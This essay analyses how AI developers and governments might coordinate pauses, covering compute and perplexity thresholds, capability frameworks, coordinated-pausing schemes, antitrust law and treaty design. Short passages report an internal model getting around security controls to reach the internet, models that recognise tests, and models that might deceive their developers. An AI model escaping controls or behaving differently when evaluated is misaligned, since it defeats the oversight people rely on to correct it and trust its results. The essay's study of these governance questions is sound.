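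### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they defend compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. The results of that examination would then determine which safeguards to use.

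Some mistakes in a filter are tolerable if testing is cheap compared with training. The European Commission put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros, so a million euros of testing would add a few per cent. If cost is proportional to compute, a 10^23 FLOP run would cost a few hundred thousand euros, less than the same tests. This is a good reason to set the threshold high and exempt most university projects.

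Harmless models above the line take up some of their developers' time, but dangerous models below it are a bigger problem. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, including its size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles. This could bring in a model like DeepSeek-V3. California has no such route, because SB 53 excludes any model below the compute line, according to the same California State Assembly analysis.

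A rough compute threshold can be useful for deciding whom to test, but a pause needs a more exact one. If developers promised to stop at 10^26 training operations, one that got the same ability from 3 × 10^25 would keep its promise and still gain the lead that the others had given up.

### Levels that each company sets for itself

Capability levels avoid this problem because they are based directly on what a model can do. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

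The promise to stop was strong as written, but each company chose its own thresholds and tests, so two companies could both keep it while stopping at very different points. Under the commitments, companies were to consult outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but no one else had a veto.

OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which in April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its two capability levels were "High", for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for models that could open new ones. A model would count as Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at either level needed safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development. OpenAI was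 to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

Anthropic began with a numbered series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter security and safeguards than the last. It applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability. It has since defined separate thresholds for particular dangers. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, but a different company might have counted that much help as crossing the threshold.

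There is no way to convert one company's levels into another's. A rival can't tell from OpenAI's "High" rating whether Anthropic would have applied the same safeguards, or whether the two companies tried equally hard to make their models do something dangerous during testing.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that in August, when OpenAI could not yet rule this out, it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Despite the rating, OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations two days after the announcement, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

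This is consistent with a framework that allows release if the safeguards are good enough. But it shows that even the highest level set a condition for going ahead, and that OpenAI decided whether it had met that condition.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September. Business Standard links the pause to an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. That incident, which OpenAI could not dispute, seems to have led to a broader halt than the Critical rating had.

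The rating also placed no duty on anyone else, so Google and Anthropic could carry on as before, whatever their own models could do. The April 2025 framework let OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This works like a conditional pledge in reverse, because one company's lower standard gives another a reason to lower its own.

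### One number for every laboratory

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

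He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. The last column of the table converts each score into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

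| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known | 50–51% |

More efficient training methods loosen a compute threshold but not a perplexity limit, because a better-trained model gets a lower perplexity score however little compute it used. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought a perplexity limit was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, in a comment that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Before training, though, a developer can only estimate the score.

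Average scores per token aren't comparable between companies whose models split text differently. Suppose one model splits a 12-byte passage into three tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another splits it into four with an average of 0.6. Both total 2.4, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second appears better because its average is lower. Dividing each total by the 12 bytes removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure. His comparison didn't need it because Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI, which let it use the same test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

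That exchange is the best evidence so far that a common measure could work, though it involved only one willing partner. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The test data would have to stay secret from developers so that they couldn't train on it, but an independent checker would need access to it to check the results. Companies normally want high scores, but one close to the limit would want a lower score, and could leave material resembling the test out of its training data to get one.

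Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its score. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. If every developer stopped at 0.70, they could still compete through reasoning and other later training. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which would make the standard harder to cheat but bring back some of the disagreements that a single number avoids.

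The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equally spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

### How much smarter than people?

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

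The two principles address different dangers. The first would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, because people might lose control of something they can't understand. The second concerns models that might deceive their developers or help criminals, and better safeguards could eventually satisfy it. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. The new proposal would limit superintelligence without ruling it out.

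Perplexity can't show how far a model exceeds people, because models that weren't superintelligent had already passed people on this measure by 2022. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, found that people did worse than even fairly small models of the time. Developers would need another way to compare a model with people, and neither essay offers one.

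OpenAI did not name a figure either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki set no initial limit or starting date. Altman called the later proposal a "high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay also leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Without a specific limit or date, it is closer to an invitation to choose a focal point than to a focal point itself.

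### Can private tests coordinate rivals?

In the earlier model of two developers, when a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for each, a developer should pause only if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will too. Suppose A thinks B is 90% likely to stop once B's own tests show that its model is dangerous, but that those tests have only a 60% chance of flagging a model A would consider dangerous. The chance that B stops in time is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, so A races. With a shared test that has a 90% chance of flagging such a model, the chance rises to 81%, and A pauses. The shared test changes A's decision by making A surer of what B's promise means, without making either company more honest or more afraid of a catastrophe.

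SB 53 makes the capability levels that companies set for themselves legally binding, but it doesn't require companies to use the same levels. Each large developer must define when a model could pose a catastrophic risk (MultiState, 2025), and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published rules. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A precise threshold makes a violation easier for the state to prove, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one.

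On the same day as OpenAI's second essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Outside testers could apply one definition to every company, which companies' private levels do not provide. They would still face models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Pachocki expects to grow.

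The heads of two leading developers thus agree on having thresholds but not on what to measure. Thezvi writes that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has named no concrete alternative to perplexity. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so American securities rules may also have prevented it from publishing its own scores before 14 December. The companies are like the two friends who want to spend the evening together but favour different pubs, except that each company also knows far more than the other about how its own models would score.

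## Would AI companies pause if their rivals did?

If developers agreed on a threshold, they would still have to decide what the others do when one of them reaches it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposed that a dangerous test result at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. Several companies have since made promises about slowing down, but most of these don't depend on what rivals do, and none carries a penalty that would hold a company to a joint pause.

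### One failure stops everyone

The scheme has five steps. First, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Second, when a model fails, its developer stops training it, keeps it off the market and stops work on similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research, so that nobody else can quickly build a similar model. Third, the other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Fourth, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Fifth, work resumes only when the developers meet set safety thresholds.

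Under this scheme, OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks could have stopped work on similar models at Google and Anthropic. A developer that reports a failure doesn't fall behind, because its rivals stop too, so it has less reason to hide a bad result than if it had to pause alone. It would still gain by saying nothing and carrying on, though. Rivals whose own models had passed every test could object that the pause protects the leader's lead. They could also claim that their models aren't similar to the one that failed, and Alaga and Schuett leave open how to measure similarity.

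They also leave open what counts as failing. They want a very high bar because a pause is disruptive, but they don't want to miss dangerous models. False alarms matter more when developers pause together. If five developers each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 41% chance of at least one, and any false alarm would stop all five.

The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't pause risks only public criticism. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor, who tests their models and notifies everyone when one fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

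A voluntary pause could still include checks such as a whistleblower programme or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Few of the experts wanted laboratories to scrutinise one another, which is an argument for using a shared auditor instead.

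### What have companies promised?

| Promise or request | What it depends on | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter asking laboratories to pause, 2023 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing, since no laboratory had promised anything |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic having a significant lead | Anthropic judges its own lead | Criticism |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably doing the same | Nobody yet | Criticism |
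| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Nothing, though OpenAI was matching Anthropic | The evaluators, who can see how much access they get | Criticism |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Auditors the companies hire, and committees of their own boards | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic | Criticism, and legal risk if it misled investors |

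In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to halt training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. An assurance contract addresses this fear, but the letter gave laboratories no way to sign up on condition that their rivals did, and few of the people who signed can have had a training run to stop.

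Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, originally committed the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This promise is easier to keep, because a leader can stop for a while without falling behind. But two companies with similar capabilities would both carry on, and the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the race is close. A significant lead may also rarely last long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

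Breaking the policy might not break the law, because Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. To thezvi, this is evidence that a company will give regulators one set of rules and use another "for real".

In June 2026, Anthropic made a pledge that depended on its rivals' behaviour instead of its own lead. It wrote that, given a way for companies to verify one another's compliance, it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The pledge is loose, because "expect" leaves room for a change of mind and a slight slowdown would be enough to fulfil it. Anthropic said that a credible pause would need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It also wanted well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to take part.

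*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, dismisses the statement as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will never pause. Every assurance contract releases its signers if too few others sign, so that alone isn't a flaw. But nobody could tell when Anthropic's condition had been met. If the company had named the rivals and an auditor it would trust, those rivals could have completed the deal.

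### A match within hours

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluator access without waiting for others. In a post the same day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Sam Altman called it "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

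This is the clearest case so far of one leading developer moving first and another following. It was also an easy case, because letting in evaluators doesn't require a company to give up any of its lead. Even so, thezvi writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If the access improves, evaluators could later help check a harder promise, to pause training, because someone working inside a company is well placed to notice a large training run that it claims to have stopped.

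The other two steps needed governments, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies said they would do this whether or not anyone required it (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits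 in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" for its board committee to meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company has done nothing.

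None of these commitments requires anyone to pause. The Accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could each hire a different auditor with different tests. Under Alaga and Schuett's third version, an auditor who found a dangerous model at Google would alert OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would stop similar work, whereas under the Accord the auditor would report to Google's board.

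### Anthropic goes first

On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Unlike OpenAI's halt in September, the delay wasn't a response to a security incident.

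Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to safety research. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These are unilateral first moves, and Anthropic can reverse them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up for part of the delay. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are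 due to follow, which is harder to fake than a changed date.

Outsiders can't check the date because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence of a delay is that Anthropic had already told investors in October, before selling shares to the public, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement to investors could have led to legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

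Accepting a delay is evidence that a company is serious about pausing only if companies that aren't serious would be less likely to accept it. In the earlier model of two developers, with a loss of 200 from a catastrophe, a developer needs to be at least 56% sure that its rival will pause. Suppose it is initially 50% sure that the rival is serious and would keep a joint pledge. If 80% of serious companies would accept a delay but only 40% of the others would, seeing the rival accept one raises its confidence to 67%, which is enough for it to pause. If the delay sacrifices so little that 70% of the others would accept it too, its confidence rises only to 53%, and it keeps racing.

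How much the delay sets Anthropic back therefore matters, and people disagree about it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are so close. Tech Trenches counters that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and that its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. An earlier delay seems to have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

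### Why ask for a law?

Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Unlike the 14 days, this is a call for a law, and no company has promised to do it. He wants the wait in addition to mandatory tests and capability thresholds.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He says today's systems can't do this but may be able to soon. The next table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if each model had to finish its wait before work on the next began.

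| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

At 180 days per model, the 14-day wait makes almost no difference. At 30 days, a company that waits produces about eight generations a year while a rival that doesn't wait produces twelve. A voluntary wait would therefore put a company only slightly behind now, but much further behind when the wait was most needed, which is a good reason to want a law before then. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because developers could still use older models during the wait. They might also avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, none of which produces a "much more capable" model.

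Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. In the situation he describes, one company racing is as dangerous as two, so a joint pause works only if every company takes part.

### Stop, slow down or carry on?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

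Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. A pause that included China would remove that reason, but people would still have to wait for new medicines, and a company confident in its safety work would still see little need to stop. Thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant developers joined it. He also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out that it couldn't.

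The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would accept a short, verified pause but not a long one, or if it would slow down but never pause. A rival deciding whether to stop would want to know which is true, to judge how far it could rely on Anthropic's June statement.

Some politicians think slowing down is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Unlike a pause, a permanent ban doesn't require deciding when to resume. But it has to define which systems it covers, and an American ban wouldn't stop a developer in China, which is Amodei's first objection.

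Others suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape them and shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

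Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare most start-ups. It would still protect the leaders from a start-up trying to catch up, because the start-up would face the full testing requirements and delays just as it became a serious competitor. This is a reason to watch who writes the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

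### Is a joint pause legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider any justification. One is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce. If all the bakeries in a town agreed to bake less bread, a court wouldn't consider whether eating less bread was good for their customers.

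A coordinated pause has the same form, because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead warns that a court might treat it as illegal *per se*. Even under the rule of reason, the court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

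AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products, a market failure that competition doesn't fix. Felstead thinks this might make a court more sympathetic to a carefully monitored pause. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, customer class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

The legal risk differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing. It is low when each company decides for itself, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. A shared auditor falls in between, since each company contracts with the auditor and not with its rivals, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. If the law orders the pause, the risk largely disappears, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

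The features that make a pause credible also help to prove that the companies made an agreement. A signed commitment shows that they agreed, a duty to notify one another shows that they coordinated, inspection records show what each had to stop, and penalties show that they meant the deal to be binding. Companies could reduce the legal risk by removing all of these features, but each would then have to guess again what the others will do.

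AI companies may face lawsuits even without a signed agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the essay and the other leaders' public replies formed an illegal agreement to slow down, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to restrict output.

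The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. By their standard, Anthropic's delay in November and its call for a mandatory wait were both lawful. Companies are legally free to make this kind of move, but it does the least to reassure a cautious rival.

### Making room for an agreement

Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start working to give people confidence in its safety. Companies need neither to let in evaluators, but it is much less clear whether they could agree to stop training without one.

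The Accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. But it would be weak protection, because the Accord has no legal force and can't prevent customers or states from suing, even if federal officials choose not to.

Felstead proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on safety agreements. The two agencies were already holding a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and they could use the guidance to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement but leave them exposed to other lawsuits.

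He considers a statute the cleanest solution, though in June he saw no sign of one coming soon. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, the law would remove most of the antitrust risk and could add the penalty for defecting that is needed to escape a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. A narrower exemption might let them share test results and pause dates but not prices, customers or plans for products unrelated to the danger.

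### Could the researchers stop instead?

A proposal from May 2026 would bypass the companies' leaders through an assurance contract for labour. Researchers would pledge to stop work if some number *N* of their colleagues at each laboratory did the same. A researcher who fears that stopping would only help a rival laboratory can sign safely, because the pledge takes effect only if people at the rival stop too.

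Setting a target for every laboratory makes the pledge fairer but harder to trigger. If each of five laboratories has an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. The laboratory with the least worried staff could hold up all the others. Some of the most worried people may have already left, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, and they can't count towards their former laboratory's total.

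Choosing *N* is also difficult. If it is 20, a large laboratory can reassign people and carry on. If it is half the research staff, hardly anyone will expect the pledge to succeed, and people who expect it to fail have little reason to risk their careers by signing.

An employer that learned who had signed could sideline them before the pledge took effect. An organiser could keep the names secret and publish only the totals, but people would then have to trust the totals. Secrecy would also prevent well-known researchers from persuading others by signing openly.

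Then the signers would have to follow through, which might mean losing their salaries and unvested shares. Most of the Free State Project's signers didn't move even after it reached its target. An organiser could ask for signed resignation letters and deliver them only when every laboratory had reached *N*. That is about as close to escrow as a promise to stop work can get, although a company could offer people more money to come back.

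A pledge among employees may carry less antitrust risk than one among their employers, but it may still carry some. The lawsuit over the slowdown cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories as early evidence of coordination, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Researchers may also be losing their leverage. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to its systems. People still direct much of that work, so a large walkout would hurt today. But if AI systems take over more of the research, losing the same *N* people in a few years could barely slow a laboratory down.

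## Could governments make an agreement to limit AI that holds?

A government can order every company in its territory to stop training larger models, but it can't order companies abroad to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years.

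Like an assurance contract, a treaty can ease a state's fear of stopping alone by binding no state until enough have ratified it.

### When does a treaty start?

| Treaty | What has to happen before it takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986 | In force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed |
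| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of greenhouse gas emissions | In force in November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Never in force |

Under the Montreal Protocol clause reproduced in UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty's entry into force depended on how many states ratified it and how much of the controlled substances they consumed. Eleven small countries couldn't have brought the treaty into force on their own, and no single small country could block it.

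The nuclear test-ban treaty can't take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Even if each were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10%. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. The treaty may still have worked as a focal point for not testing, since North Korea was the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the two decades after 1998.

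An AI treaty should not take effect just because a set number of states have joined, since most states have few advanced chips. A better clause might require that the United States and China join, and that the members together hold 90% of the world's AI chips. Naming the two states would give each a veto, but either could ruin the treaty by staying out anyway. Negotiators could calculate each state's share of chips as of a past date, as they did with consumption for the Montreal Protocol, so that no state could change the shares by buying chips during the talks.

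A treaty can also take effect easily but achieve little. The Paris Agreement reached its threshold for taking effect in less than a year, but it lets each country choose its own target. The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the climate experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the agreement doesn't give countries the assurance they need.

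### Why would a state stay in?

No court or police force can make a sovereign state comply with a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. This means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study such treaties, and both suggest that such treaties can achieve little.

For example, suppose ten states can each limit their pollution. Doing so costs a state 25 and is worth 10 to every state, including itself. If only two states joined a treaty, each would get 20 in benefits at a cost of 25, so a treaty needs at least three members. With three, each member comes out 5 ahead. If one left, the other two would stop limiting pollution and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. But a fourth state gets 30 by staying out and only 15 by joining. The treaty therefore stops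 at three members and produces a total gain of 225, compared with 750 if all ten took part.

If limiting pollution cost 95 instead of 25, it would be worthwhile only if all ten states joined, so the treaty would end if any state left. Each state would gain only 5. Treaties of this kind can attract fewer members when there is more to gain from cooperating.

An entry clause that requires all ten states to ratify would solve this if the states kept to it, because each would get 75 by ratifying and nothing by refusing. But if one state refuses, the other nine can still get 65 each from a treaty without it, so they will be tempted to drop the clause. One of Barrett's two models accounts for this temptation by allowing only punishments that the members wouldn't want to renegotiate.

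The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs by banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Suppose the ten states do the same, and each outsider loses 4 for every member it can't trade with.

| One state's choice | 2 others join | 3 others join | 4 others join | 9 others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 5 | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| Stay out, no trade ban | 0 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
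| Stay out, trade ban | 0 | 18 | 24 | 54 |

Under the trade ban, a treaty with three members is still stable, but so is one with all ten states. Once four states have joined, each of the others does better by joining too. If the treaty also takes effect only with five members, a state that ratifies never does worse than one that refuses. The five-member minimum gets the group past the sizes at which joining leaves a state worse off, and the trade ban then gives members a reason to stay.

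Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* also distinguishes joining a treaty, which sanctions can turn into a coordination game, from supplying the public good, which remains a prisoner's dilemma. He criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, for concentrating on targets and timetables instead of ways to secure participation and compliance. The Montreal Protocol also included payments to poorer countries, but Barrett thinks these mainly shifted the problem to making the rich countries pay.

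States have an excellent record of complying with treaties, but this may only mean that they sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Some economists have made this argument about the Montreal Protocol, but Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

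### A draft treaty for AI

The MIRI draft would restrict trade in chips much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in chemicals. Members wouldn't normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. That would give countries that import their chips a strong reason to join. The United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and China, which is developing its own supply, would have less reason to stay in.

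| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it first |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Declared within 120 days, then monitored |
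| Research into more efficient training or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |

The training limit is a tenth of Europe's main compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out training DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more compute.

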